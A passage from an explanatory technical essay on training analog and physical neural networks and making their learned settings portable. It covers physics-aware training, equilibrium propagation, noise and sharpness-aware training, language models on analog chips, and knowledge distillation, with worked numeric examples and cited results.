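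The earlier version also explains why such small errors matter so much. Suppose each layer actually computes 2*x*^1.1 but the model uses 2.01*x*^1.1. The model is off by 0.5% after one layer, 3% after five, and about 30% after 20, because each layer magnifies the errors of the one before. Errors also build up during training, since every step starts from the settings the last one produced. Wright and colleagues consider this the bigger problem, because training takes many more steps than a network has layers.

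The vowel data set has only 273 examples, 49 of them in the test set, and a simple linear model can classify them almost perfectly, so 93% accuracy is not impressive in itself. But the comparison between the two training methods is convincing, because a difference of more than 50 percentage points is much too large to be due to chance, even with so few test examples.

Offline training works for some hardware. Wright and colleagues note that others have used it accurately at large scale, though only in analog electronics, where simulations are good and factories control fabrication closely. Momeni and colleagues write that an approximate model with random noise is often enough if the device has no serious defects or strong nonlinear effects.

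### How physics-aware training works

Physics-aware training is a form of online training. It uses the real device to find out how wrong the output is, and a digital model only to work out which way to change the settings:

1. The training program sends an example and the current settings to the device.
2. The device produces an output, which the program measures and compares with the target.
3. The program uses the digital model to estimate how the loss would change if each setting rose slightly. In a network of several layers, it does this with the signals it measured at each layer, not with simulated ones.
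4. The program changes the settings slightly in the direction that should lower the loss, and starts again with new examples.

For a single layer, the update is

θ_new = θ − η · (∂*f*_model/∂θ)ᵀ · ∂*L*/∂*y*, with *y* = *f*_device(*x*, θ)

The error term ∂*L*/∂*y* comes from the measured output *y*. Only the first factor, which describes how the output responds to the settings, comes from the model.

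Device A from the earlier example shows why a wrong model can still lead to the right setting. Suppose the engineers believe that its gain is 1.0, but it is actually 1.2. Offline training would give a setting of 0.6, and A would output 0.72 instead of 0.6. Physics-aware training can start from that setting. The measured error is 0.12 and the modeled gain is 1.0, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the program lowers the setting by 0.06 to 0.54. A now outputs 0.648. The next step brings the setting to 0.516 and the output to 0.619, and further steps approach 0.5 and 0.6. The wrong gain affects only the size of the steps, and training stops when the real output is correct.

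According to Wright and colleagues, the estimated gradient only has to point within 90 degrees of the true gradient, although a poor estimate slows training. In one test, they simulated a network of oscillators whose behaviour differed from the training model by more than 20%. After physics-aware training, the network still classified 99.1% of handwritten digits correctly.

They also trained three real systems to recognise handwritten digits. A metal plate that vibrated in response to the image reached 87% accuracy, and a circuit built around a transistor reached 93%, although the model of the circuit was off by 5–10%. Digital layers combined with laser pulses reached 97%, while the digital layers alone reached roughly 90%.

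These systems are much smaller than modern AI models. Momeni and colleagues report that by 2024 the method had trained an optical network with 10,000 parameters, and the chip that Zhao and colleagues trained in 2026 has about the same number of adjustable regions. Preparing the model for that chip took 43 hours, during which the team projected 10,000 random patterns onto the chip and sent 50 different light signals through each one. The chip then learned each new task in 10 to 20 minutes, and the model remained accurate for weeks.

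Physics-aware training doesn't save energy during training, because a digital computer still calculates the gradients. It also doesn't make the settings portable. Using the same inaccurate model, device A learned 0.5, but device B would learn 0.75. This suggests that a manufacturer could use one approximate model for many similar devices, but would still have to train each device separately.

### Learning without a model of the device

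Perturbation methods need no model of the device, only the ability to change its settings and measure the loss. The simplest one raises a single setting slightly, runs the device again and checks whether the loss went up or down. But a complete gradient takes one extra run for every setting. At a million runs per second, a device with a trillion settings, as many as the largest AI models have weights, would need more than 11 days for a single training step.

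A faster version, simultaneous perturbation, changes all the settings at once in random directions. Suppose a device has two settings, and the true gradient is 3 for the first and 1 for the second. If the program raises both by a small amount *c*, the loss rises by 4*c*, so it estimates a gradient of 4 for each. If it raises the first and lowers the second, the loss rises by 2*c*, so it estimates 2 and −2. Averaging the two trials gives the correct values, 3 and 1. Each trial needs only a couple of runs, however many settings there are. But the effects of the other settings add noise to each estimate, so larger networks need more trials.

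Momeni and colleagues report that perturbation methods have worked well for training small networks directly on chips. But in 2024 they found few complete hardware implementations, and they expect the methods to scale poorly because the number of updates grows in proportion to the number of settings.

Other methods keep the layer-by-layer structure of backpropagation but require less knowledge of the device. Backpropagation sends the error back through the same weights that carried the signals forward, so it needs their exact values. Etter (2025), in *The brain as a blueprint*, describes feedback alignment, which instead sends the error back through fixed random weights. During training, the forward weights adjust until this random feedback becomes useful. A related method uses only the signs of the forward weights, and in some cases it has come close to the accuracy of backpropagation on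 ImageNet. Both results suggest that a rough gradient is enough. In hardware, however, feedback alignment has usually required some knowledge of each neuron's nonlinear function. Momeni and colleagues also report that a common version loses accuracy, especially in the convolutional networks used for images.

Some devices can carry out the backward pass themselves. In certain optical circuits, light travels equally well in both directions, so experimenters can send the error backwards through the circuit and measure the gradient there. This method needs no separate model of the device's weights, but it works only if the light loses very little power or loses it evenly across the circuit. Most of these experiments still use a digital computer for the nonlinear steps.

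### Local learning rules

With a local learning rule, each part of the device adjusts itself using only nearby signals. In one method Momeni and colleagues describe, each layer processes a correct example and an incorrect one, and training changes the layer's settings so that its two responses differ. No error signal has to pass between layers. Experimenters have used this method to train acoustic, microwave and optical networks without detailed knowledge of how their nonlinear layers behave. Updating the settings still requires some knowledge of how each layer responds to them.

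Equilibrium propagation uses the physics of the device to find the gradient. It applies to systems that settle into a state that minimizes energy or a similar quantity, as a network of resistors does. Suppose one resistor connects a 1-volt source to an output point, and a second resistor connects that point to ground. The two conductances are equal, so the output is 0.5 volts, but the target is 0.6 volts.

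The network first settles freely, with 0.5 volts across each resistor. The experimenter then nudges the output slightly towards the target, to 0.51 volts. This leaves 0.49 volts across the first resistor and 0.51 across the second. Each conductance *g* then changes according to the voltage across it in the two states:

Δ*g* ∝ *V*_free² − *V*_nudged²

For the first resistor this is 0.25 − 0.2401 = 0.0099, so its conductance rises. For the second it is 0.25 − 0.2601 = −0.0101, so its conductance falls. Both changes raise the output towards 0.6. The same rule works in a large network, where the change to each resistor still depends only on its own two voltages. Nobody has to know the exact conductances, but the designer has to know that the network settles in this way and how the energy depends on each setting.

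The rule requires the device to compare two states that it can't be in at the same time. Experimenters have implemented such schemes on a memristor array and on a machine from the quantum computer company D-Wave. The D-Wave version recognised handwritten digits as accurately as software did, but both experiments used external memory to store the first state. Other prototypes avoid this by coupling two copies of the network, one for each state. That presumably makes mismatch a problem again, since the two copies have to behave alike. The largest tests that Momeni and colleagues mention, on a reduced version of ImageNet, were simulations.

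### Living neurons

Cultures of living neurons are the clearest example of knowledge that is lost with its hardware. Researchers grow the cells on arrays of electrodes that record and stimulate their activity, and the culture learns by changing its synapses. An engineer can write down device A's setting of 0.5 and use it as a starting point for B, but a culture has no such list of settings. Patel, Tanveer and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* that engineers can manufacture digital processors precisely but cannot yet replicate the synaptic interactions of living networks. Engineers therefore cannot build a second culture with the same connections, and what the first one has learned is lost when its cells die.

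## How analog settings can be made portable

Engineers can read and write the settings of most electronic and optical devices, which they can't do with the connections in a culture of neurons. They can therefore transfer what one device has learned to another in several ways. They can measure both devices and convert the settings, train settings that work on every device of the same design, or load shared settings into each device and briefly adjust them there.

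### Measuring each device and converting the settings

In the two-device example, A has a gain of 1.2 and a learned setting of 0.5, and B has a gain of 0.8. Anyone who knows both gains can calculate the right setting for B:

θ_B = θ_A · *d*_A / *d*_B = 0.5 × 1.2 / 0.8 = 0.75

This is easy because each device has only one setting and one gain. In larger devices, the settings often affect one another. For example, many photonic chips tune their components with tiny heaters, and each heater also warms its neighbours. If any setting can affect any other, a device with *n* settings has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs to measure. That is about 50 million pairs for 10,000 settings and 500 billion for a million, and some effects may depend on three or more settings at once. Usually only neighbouring parts interact strongly, so there are fewer pairs to measure, but engineers have to know which interactions matter.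 Thompson's evolved circuit used cells that had no wired path to the output, so engineers who checked only the obvious connections would have missed them.

Engineers can search for settings that make a digital twin of B behave like A, without measuring every interaction. But small errors in the twin can ruin the result, as they did in the vowel experiment.

Memristor grids are easier to convert because each conductance stands for one weight, or part of one, and engineers can check it separately. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual write-and-check procedure. The programming circuit sends a pulse to a memristor, reads the conductance, compares it with the target and sends another pulse if necessary. Engineers don't need to know in advance how a particular memristor responds to pulses, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of memristors.

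Write-and-check programming removes most of the differences between devices, but each conductance still ends up slightly off its target. Engineers can also calibrate each column's output with a scale and an offset, but those two numbers can't undo separate errors in hundreds of conductances, which keep fluctuating and drifting after calibration. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) reports that the circuitry for calibrating every column can take up as much chip area as the converters that turn the columns' currents into digital numbers, so many designs use one calibration for a whole grid.

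Conversion works well for small networks. In *High-accuracy inference using HfOxSy/HfS2 Memristors*, Xhameni and Lombardo (2025) measured how their memristors respond to pulses and found they could reliably program 31 weight values. They then simulated grids of these memristors using digitally trained weights. The simulated networks lost less than 0.07% in accuracy on handwritten digits and less than 1% on CIFAR-10 photographs. The paper also describes an earlier experiment in which Yao and colleagues adapted digitally trained weights to their physical memristors. That system recognised 96.19% of handwritten digits, compared with 97.99% for the digital version.

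### Scanning a chip and translating its settings

The gears to ascension (2023), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, argued in *Hinton* that Hinton overestimates how hard it would be to copy a mortal chip. Engineers can already examine the inside of a finished processor. They could scan an analog chip in the same way and pass the scan to a "scan-to-hardware converter", an AI program trained to work out the settings for another chip.

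Such a scan would have to capture electrical properties as well as the layout, because transistors that look identical may pass different currents. To build the converter, engineers would need scans of many chips and measurements of how each behaves. They would also have to scan or measure the new chip, because the right settings depend on both the old chip and the new one. This work might be worthwhile for a mass-produced design, but hardly for a one-off laboratory device.

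The post reports no experiment. Its author expects the copy to be inexact and proposes training it afterwards to imitate the original, which requires either a working original or a good record of its outputs. The objection is reasonable against the claim that nobody could ever copy a mortal chip, but it doesn't show that copying one would take few resources.

### Training settings that tolerate differences

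Nobody has to measure individual devices if the same settings work on all of them. A large network usually has many different settings with a similarly low loss, and some tolerate errors much better than others.

A flat minimum can be a better choice for an imprecise device than a sharp minimum with a lower loss. Suppose the loss for a single setting θ is 50(θ − 1)² near θ = 1 and 0.02 + 0.5(θ − 3)² near θ = 3. If a device shifts the setting by 0.1, the loss rises from 0 to 0.5 at the first minimum, but only from 0.02 to 0.025 at the second, which is flatter.

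One way to find flat minima is to add random errors to the weights during training. In the version that Büchel and colleagues use, the training program changes every weight *w* before each run:

*w*_noisy = *w* + γ · *w*_max · τ

Here *w*_max is the size of the largest weight in the same column, and τ is a random number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The best value of γ was 0.02 to 0.03, so a typical error was 2–3% of the largest weight. If the errors have a typical size σ, training with noise minimises approximately

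*L*(θ) + ½ σ² *L*″(θ)

where *L*″ is the curvature of the loss. With σ = 0.1 this comes to 0.5 for the sharp minimum and 0.025 for the flat one, so the program now prefers the flat one.

Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, look for flat minima more directly. They minimise the error plus a penalty on the size of its gradient:

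*L*₁(θ) = *L*(θ) + α ‖∂*L*/∂θ‖

The constant α determines how much the penalty counts. The gradient is zero at the exact bottom of any minimum, but it grows much faster around a sharp one, and training rarely stays exactly at the bottom. Calculating the effect of the penalty directly would take second derivatives, which are too expensive for large networks. Sharpness-aware training approximates it with a two-step update:

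1. The program calculates the gradient at the current settings and moves a small distance *r* uphill, to θ_up = θ + *r* · (∂*L*/∂θ) / ‖∂*L*/∂θ‖. This is roughly the worst point nearby.
2. It calculates the gradient again at θ_up and uses it to change the original settings, so that θ_new = θ − η · ∂*L*/∂θ(θ_up).

In the example with two low points, suppose that θ starts at 1.1, the learning rate η is 0.01 and *r* is 0.1. An ordinary training step lands exactly on the sharp minimum at 1. The two-step update first moves up to 1.2, where the gradient is 20, and then uses that gradient to change θ from 1.1 to 0.9. The next update returns θ to 1.1, so it never settles. Around the flat minimum, the gradients are a hundred times smaller, and θ settles within 0.001 of 3.

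### Xu and colleagues' tests

Xu and colleagues simulated a photonic mesh to test whether settings can move between devices. The mesh was a 64-by-64 grid of small optical circuits that split light, delay part of it and recombine it. It formed the last layer of a network that recognised handwritten digits, and the earlier layers were digital. The team gave each simulated device its own random errors in how it split and delayed the light. Without these errors, ordinary offline training reached 97.4% accuracy.

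| Training method | Accuracy with device errors | Accuracy after transfer to other devices | Largest curvature of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary offline training | 69.1% | – | 130 |
| Physics-aware training | 67.7% | – | – |
| Online training with a learned device model | 92.3% | 58.6% | 246 |
| Sharpness-aware training, offline | 94.1% | – | 0.63 |
| Sharpness-aware training, online | 96.1% | 95.2% | 0.39 |

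Offline training uses no device, so the offline results in the second column already show how well the settings work on hardware not used in training.

Physics-aware training did badly here, although it had worked with imperfect models in Wright and colleagues' experiments. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the error-free model, whose gradients differed too much from the true ones. Using a learned model of the device fixed the problem, but training took more than three times as long as offline sharpness-aware training. The resulting settings were also even less portable than those from ordinary offline training. They fitted one device's errors closely and lay in a very sharp minimum. Combining sharpness-aware with physics-aware training gave better results on the original device and on the others.

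Xu and colleagues also ran an experiment on real hardware, using four of the 16 microrings on a silicon chip. Microrings are tiny loops that pass more or less light depending on their temperature. The team measured how one ring responded to its heating current and treated all the rings as identical, although they differ. They also ignored heat leaking between rings. With ordinary training the chip recognised 80% of handwritten digits, and with sharpness-aware training 97%, close to the 98% they expected in theory. When they switched off the temperature control and the chip was 2 °C colder than during the measurements, accuracy was 52% with ordinary training and 91% with sharpness-aware training.

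This experiment shows that settings based on one ring's response can work on several rings that differ from it. It used only one chip, so it doesn't test transfer between chips. All these tests used handwritten digits, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning, and they provide little evidence about networks with billions of weights.

### Errors that training did not anticipate

Training for tolerance only helps with the kinds of error it includes. In another of Xu and colleagues' experiments, a display sent images through a panel that dimmed each pixel by a set amount. After ordinary training, turning the panel by one degree reduced accuracy from 98% to 43%. Sharpness-aware training kept it at 98%, but the team had to include the rotation angle in the uphill step. Noise on individual weights would be a poor substitute, because a rotation moves all the pixels together.

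If nobody has a good model of the errors, the training data can come from several real devices. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards transferable lightweight neuromorphic computing through a model-free temporal-switch framework*, did this with memristors whose response to a signal depends on what they received shortly before. The memristors transform the signal in their own way, and trained output weights turn their responses into an answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained the weights on one set of three memristors and used those weights with another set, the system recognised 28.2% of spoken digits. Training on three sets in turn raised this to 92.4%, with no adjustment to the tested set.

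That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the tested set shared two of its three memristors with one of the training sets. In a more convincing test, with single memristors of a different material, accuracy rose from 13.8% to 89.4%, about as good as training on the tested memristor itself (88%). The method worked best when the new devices fell within the range of variation in the training devices. A manufacturer would therefore have to sample widely from the devices it produces and watch for changes in them.

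### Adjusting shared settings on each device

In the two-device example, each device could also start from the best shared setting and correct it with a few steps of online training. Similarly, Thompson's circuit recovered quickly after he moved it.

The simplest adjustment is to recalibrate the outputs. *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip* (2025) reports running ALBERT, a small language model, on a real chip, with its 7.1 million weights stored in the conductances of 28.3 million devices. Average accuracy on seven language tasks was only 1.8% below the digital version, and training the weights to tolerate hardware errors accounted for 4.4% of the accuracy. Drift then lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, but recalibration reduced this loss to under 1%. Recalibration works well against drift because the conductances mostly fade together,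 so a larger gain can make up for much of the change.

Low-rank adaptation can correct more than a gain. The original weight matrix *W* stays fixed in the analog grid, and training changes only two thin matrices, *P* and *Q*, whose product adds a correction:

*y* = *Wx* + *PQx*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If *P* has eight columns and *Q* has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing using low-rank adapters* applies this idea to language models, with the original weights in analog hardware and the small matrices outside it.

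The correction can also go into analog hardware. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) simulates this for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Analog devices can store only a limited number of levels, so a very small weight change may have no effect. Li and colleagues therefore add up small changes digitally and program the device only when the total is large enough. In their simulations, the adapted models predicted new text better.

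A correction built from 65,536 numbers can't cancel all the random errors in 16.8 million conductances, because those errors have no simple pattern. It can only counteract the errors that matter most for the task. Each device also needs its own training data and time, and may need more whenever it drifts.

### Language models on analog hardware

The models that researchers now study for analog chips are about a thousand times larger than ALBERT. Their developers rarely publish the training data, so Büchel and colleagues had each model generate 20 billion tokens of new text. They then used distillation, training a copy of each model to reproduce the original's outputs on this text while adding noise to the copy's weights and capping the largest ones.

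Cutting off large weights helped even more than adding noise. The largest weight in a column gets the highest conductance, so one very large weight forces the others into the low part of the range, where errors are proportionally larger. Training Phi-3-mini, a model with more than 3 billion weights, took about 230 hours on 96 graphics processors, but this only has to be done once because every chip can use the same result.

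Büchel and colleagues simulated ten patterns of programming error, based on noise measurements from a real chip. On a test of school mathematics, the original Phi-3-mini averaged 58.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points between patterns. The noise-trained version averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The original scored 79.9% when run digitally without these errors, so noise training made the weights much more portable but did not recover all of the lost accuracy.

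Noise can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. The original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of them on digital hardware but 73% on average with simulated noise. The noise-trained version refused 81% with noise.

Karfakis and Gupta avoid retraining by changing how the hardware represents the weights. They apply a rotation, which mixes several numbers without changing their overall size. For example, it can turn 4, 0, 0 and 0 into 2, 2, 2 and −2, which halves the largest number. Rotated weights use the range of conductances more evenly, and a digital processor reverses the rotation afterwards. The method also subtracts the average input before the analog calculation and adds its contribution back digitally. Together, these steps add less than 1% to the number of operations.

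In simulations of Phi-4, a 14-billion-weight model, this raised the average score on four tests from 27.0%, roughly the level of guessing, to 72.2%, compared with 74.4% for the digital model. Smaller models fell further below their digital scores. Karfakis and Gupta also reproduced Büchel and colleagues' setting, where their own method scored slightly lower than noise training, with 78.4% against 79.7% for Phi-3-mini and 42.8% against 45.5% for a 1-billion-weight Llama model.

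Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Autoregression*, used 16 real chips that store weights in flash memory. The chips did the multiplications by fixed weights, and digital hardware did everything else. Before loading a model, the team moved weights from each chip's faulty columns to spare ones. The score of Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, dropped from 74.8% to 51.2% on school mathematics.

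LLaDA-8B, which is about the same size, lost less. Llama writes one token after another and can't go back, so an early wrong word affects everything that follows. LLaDA is a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks over several rounds, leaving the least certain words until more of the text is in place. Its score fell from 70.2% to 62.8% with 256 rounds and only from 74.1% to 71.2% with 512, but each answer took twice as long with 512.

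| Model | Weights | Digital score | Analog score, original weights | Analog score, adapted weights | Analog hardware | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 45.5% | 35.7% | 40.9% | Simulated | Büchel and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | Over 3 billion | 70.0% | 62.0% | 66.2% | Simulated | Büchel and colleagues |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 74.4% | 27.0% | 72.2% | Simulated | Karfakis and Gupta |
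| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 74.8% | 51.2% | – | Real chips for part of the work | Feng and colleagues |
| LLaDA-8B (256 rounds) | 8 billion | 70.2% | 62.8% | – | Real chips for part of the work | Feng and colleagues |

The groups used different tests and assumed different hardware errors, so the table isn't a fair ranking of their methods. The best results it lists for large models come from simulations. Feng and colleagues' experiment used real chips but didn't compare the same model on separate sets of hardware, which would be the most direct test of portability.

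None of these large models ran entirely on analog hardware, because all three groups used digital processors for attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to earlier ones. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) examines what would happen if analog grids handled attention too. The grids would have to store intermediate results for the earlier tokens, and noise did the most damage to the results for the first and most recent tokens. These results are new for every text, so engineers can't adapt them in advance as they can weights. But a copy of the model doesn't need them, because they aren't part of what the model has learned.

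Model sizes have grown quickly but remain far below a trillion weights. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that earlier analog studies of large language models covered only 1 to 3 billion weights. The more important limitation for Hinton's argument is that all of these models learned on digital machines, so their developers still have the digital weights and can load them into a new chip if the old one fails. A chip that learned by itself would have no such backup unless someone read out its settings before it failed.

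### What portability costs

Settings that work on every device can't take full advantage of any one device's quirks. In the two-device example, the shared setting is wrong on both devices, and tolerance training can't change that. Large networks do better because they can spread a calculation over many parts whose errors partly cancel, but this takes more parts than a device-specific solution might need.

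The measured loss of accuracy is modest so far. Without any noise, the version of Phi-3-mini that Büchel and colleagues trained for analog chips scored 68.4% on average, compared with 70.0% for the original. Some of that loss comes from rounding at the inputs and outputs. Xu and colleagues' simulation lost no accuracy, since the tolerant settings also worked best on the device used to train them. But in both cases the hardware is supposed to carry out a known calculation, so every deviation is an error. Thompson's circuit used the physical peculiarities of its chip to do its task with very few cells, and tolerance training rules out that kind of solution.

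Tolerance training can still use physics that all devices of a design share, and rules out only the peculiarities of a single device. For example, if every crystal of a given type mixes colours of light in nearly the same way, settings that depend on this mixing are portable.

Büchel and colleagues report that the power and area of analog circuits grow exponentially with their precision, which gives some support to Hinton's claim that letting devices differ saves energy. But Karfakis and Gupta cite projections that analog chips running ordinary digital weights could be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100 graphics processor, for models that fit on the chips. If the projections are right, engineers can get much of the energy saving and keep the weights portable.

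## How distillation works and what it transfers

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student ends up with its own settings, and no one has to read or load a device's settings, as they would to convert settings, train tolerant ones or adjust shared ones.

### Matching outputs instead of settings

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, observed that people tend to identify a model's knowledge with its weights, which makes it hard to see how a different model could have the same knowledge. They suggested thinking of the knowledge as the learned mapping from inputs to outputs. In the notation for portable knowledge, device B then learns from device A by searching for settings θ_B such that

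*F*(*x*; θ_B, *d*_B) ≈ *F*(*x*; θ_A, *d*_A)

for a chosen collection of inputs *x*. The right-hand side is only a list of A's outputs. Nobody has to know A's settings or the physical properties of either device. A could be optical and B electronic, as long as both accept the same inputs and produce outputs that a training program can compare.

In the two-device example, A outputs 0.6 for an input of 1 with its setting of 0.5. B has a gain of only 0.8, so it outputs 0.4 if it starts at the same setting. That is 0.2 too low, so the program raises B's setting by half that amount, to 0.6. B now outputs 0.48, and the next correction brings the setting to 0.66 and the output to 0.528. With further steps, the setting approaches 0.75 and the output approaches 0.6. The program doesn't use either gain, only the two outputs and the fact that raising the setting raises the output.

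A device with many settings needs one of the online training methods, such as physics-aware training, with A's outputs replacing the correct answers as targets. The choice of inputs also matters more than in this example. Once B's single setting is right for one input, it is right for all of them, but a large network may match its teacher on the training inputs and differ from it on others.

### The distillation loss

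A network that classifies images gives each class a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the score of class *i* is *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. Raising it makes the probabilities more even. Suppose a teacher model scores a photograph of a dog as 5 for "dog", 3 for "wolf" and 0 for "car".

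| Class | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 5 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| Wolf | 3 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Car | 0 | 0.01 | 0.15 |

These probabilities are the soft targets. The student calculates its own probabilities *q*ᵢ at the same temperature, and training lowers the loss

*L* = −*T*² Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

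The factor *T*² keeps the corrections at about the same size when the temperature changes. A high temperature weakens them in two ways, because it divides the scores by *T* and also brings the two sets of probabilities closer together. Keeping their size steady matters when the loss has a second term that rewards the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues found that such a term helps, usually with a much smaller weight than the soft targets. A small student can't match its teacher exactly, so it helps if the student errs towards the correct answer.

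An untrained student might give all three classes the same score, and so a probability of one third each. The loss then pushes each score up or down in proportion to *T*(*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ):

| Training target | Dog | Wolf | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Soft targets, *T* = 1 | +0.54 | −0.21 | −0.33 |
| Soft targets, *T* = 4 | +0.78 | −0.05 | −0.73 |

The label on a photograph of a dog marks "wolf" and "car" as equally wrong. With soft targets at a temperature of 4, the score for "wolf" hardly changes while the score for "car" drops sharply, so the student also learns from the photograph that dogs look more like wolves than like cars.

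At very high temperatures, distillation amounts to copying the teacher's scores directly, apart from a constant. Copying every score isn't always best, because ordinary training hardly constrains the very low ones, which may be mostly noise. In tests on handwritten digits, students with at least 300 neurons in each of two layers did about equally well at any temperature above 8. Students with only 30 per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4.

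### What the smaller probabilities teach

A good classifier is nearly always confident, so most of what it has learned about similarity between classes is in the tiny probabilities it gives to wrong answers. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a handwritten 2 that the classifier gives a one-in-a-million probability of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion probability of being a 7. For another 2, these may be reversed. At a temperature of 1, such small probabilities have almost no effect on the loss. At a temperature of 20, the first image's probability of being a 3 is about half its probability of being a 2, and its probability of being a 7 is about a third of it, so the student can learn the difference.

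"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" describes a large network trained on 60,000 handwritten digits, with the images shifted slightly to teach it that position doesn't matter. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network, trained normally on unshifted images, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's soft targets at a temperature of 20, it made only 74. It had learned much of what the large network learned from the shifted images without seeing any of them.

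In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still made only 206 errors, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of those errors occurred because the student had learned that 3 is a very rare answer. After the team raised the student's built-in preference for answering 3, which is a single number, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. They chose the size of this correction using the test set, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. But one number can't describe the shape of a 3, so the student must have learned the shape from the teacher's small probabilities for other digits.

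### Full probabilities, sampled text and the student's own attempts

A language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each position in a text. A student can train on all the teacher's probabilities, but only if both models use the same vocabulary or someone maps one vocabulary to the other. Often the student gets only text the teacher has written, and trains on each token as the correct answer.

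On average, sampled tokens push the student in the same direction as full probabilities, but with far more noise. If the teacher in the dog example drew one answer at random for each training step, "car" would come up about once in 170 draws. A passage of text usually gives only one draw for each context, so the student rarely sees the less likely continuations.

A student can learn even if it sees only the class the teacher chooses for each input. *Copying Machine Learning Classifiers* (Unceta, Nin and Pujol, 2020) considers this case, in which the copier can send inputs to a classifier but has no access to its probabilities, weights or training data. The copy can be a different kind of model from the original. In principle it can be perfect, because the original always gives the same input the same label and can label an unlimited number of made-up inputs. In practice the number is limited,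 and good inputs are hard to choose without knowing the original's training data. Inputs that resemble that data show the copy how to behave on typical cases but may leave it wrong near the boundary between classes, where such data is scarce. A noisy analog teacher would be harder to copy because it might give different labels to the same input near a boundary.

Another weakness of training on the teacher's text is that the student must continue its own text when it is used. Suppose that at 1% of positions the student makes a mistake its teacher would not make. The chance that it writes 500 tokens without such a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 500, or less than 1%. After the first mistake, it has to continue a kind of text it never saw in training, so further mistakes become more likely.

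On-policy distillation deals with this by training the student on its own attempts. The student writes an answer, and the teacher reads it and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. A common loss for this is

Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

where *q*ᵢ is again the student's probability and *p*ᵢ the teacher's. Suppose the student gives a bad token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.02. This token adds 0.2 × log 10, or about 0.46, to the loss. In the ordinary distillation loss, the teacher's 0.02 determines how much the token counts, so the student's mistake has little direct effect. On-policy training therefore concentrates on what the student does wrong, but it may also teach the student to ignore good answers that it seldom tries.

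These methods differ in how long the teacher machine must keep working. Engineers can record a teacher's text or probabilities and train a student on the recording after the teacher has broken down. On-policy distillation needs a working teacher throughout training, because the teacher evaluates what the student writes, which can't be known in advance.

### How closely students match their teachers

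A student may do its task well without behaving like its teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) therefore measured how often the two give the same answer, right or wrong, on images that neither was trained on. They called this fidelity.

For a small network trained on handwritten digits, fidelity was over 99%. The team trained the teacher on only 200 images so that it would make many mistakes for the student to copy, and gave the student up to several hundred thousand images that the teacher had labelled.

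Fidelity was much lower for the small photographs in CIFAR-100. When one ResNet-56, a mid-sized image network, taught another of the same design, they agreed on fewer than 80% of the test images. The highest agreement was 86%, when five networks acted together as the teacher and the training images were heavily altered. Even that may overstate how much the student learned from its particular teacher. Models that are usually right will usually agree, and students of a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well.

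The student was large enough to copy its teacher perfectly, since the teacher's own weights would have done so, but training didn't find such weights. In a simpler test with a smaller network, ResNet-20, the student gave the same answer as its teacher on only 79% of the training images. Training more than 16 times longer raised this to 83%.

Starting the student closer to the trained teacher helped far more. Stanton and colleagues started the student from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. The student still got stuck when the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, but it reached nearly 100% agreement at 37.5%. This suggests that even a rough copy of the old device's settings could help distillation on analog hardware, although random weights differ from the errors caused by device mismatch. Starting from the weights the teacher had before its training made no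 difference, with agreement on test images at 77% either way.

Imperfect copying can be an advantage. When a network taught another of the same design, the student was sometimes more accurate than the teacher, which would be impossible if it copied every answer. Stanton and colleagues concluded that closer agreement with the teacher often does not make the student more accurate. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) partly revises this conclusion. It compared training sets of different sizes and found that students which agreed more with the teacher also gained more from distillation, though agreement always fell short of 100%. So a replacement machine trained by distillation could be as useful as the original and still answer a fair number of difficult questions differently.

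### Distillation for analog hardware

Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy Machines*, used distillation to prepare networks for imprecise analog chips. The teacher was an ordinary digital network. The student started with the teacher's weights and went through the noise training described earlier, learning to match both the correct labels and the teacher's soft targets at a temperature of 6.

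They tested the method with ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Without errors, the network's accuracy was 74.9%. They then simulated random errors with a typical size of 6% of each layer's weight range.

| Training | Accuracy with simulated errors |
|---|---|
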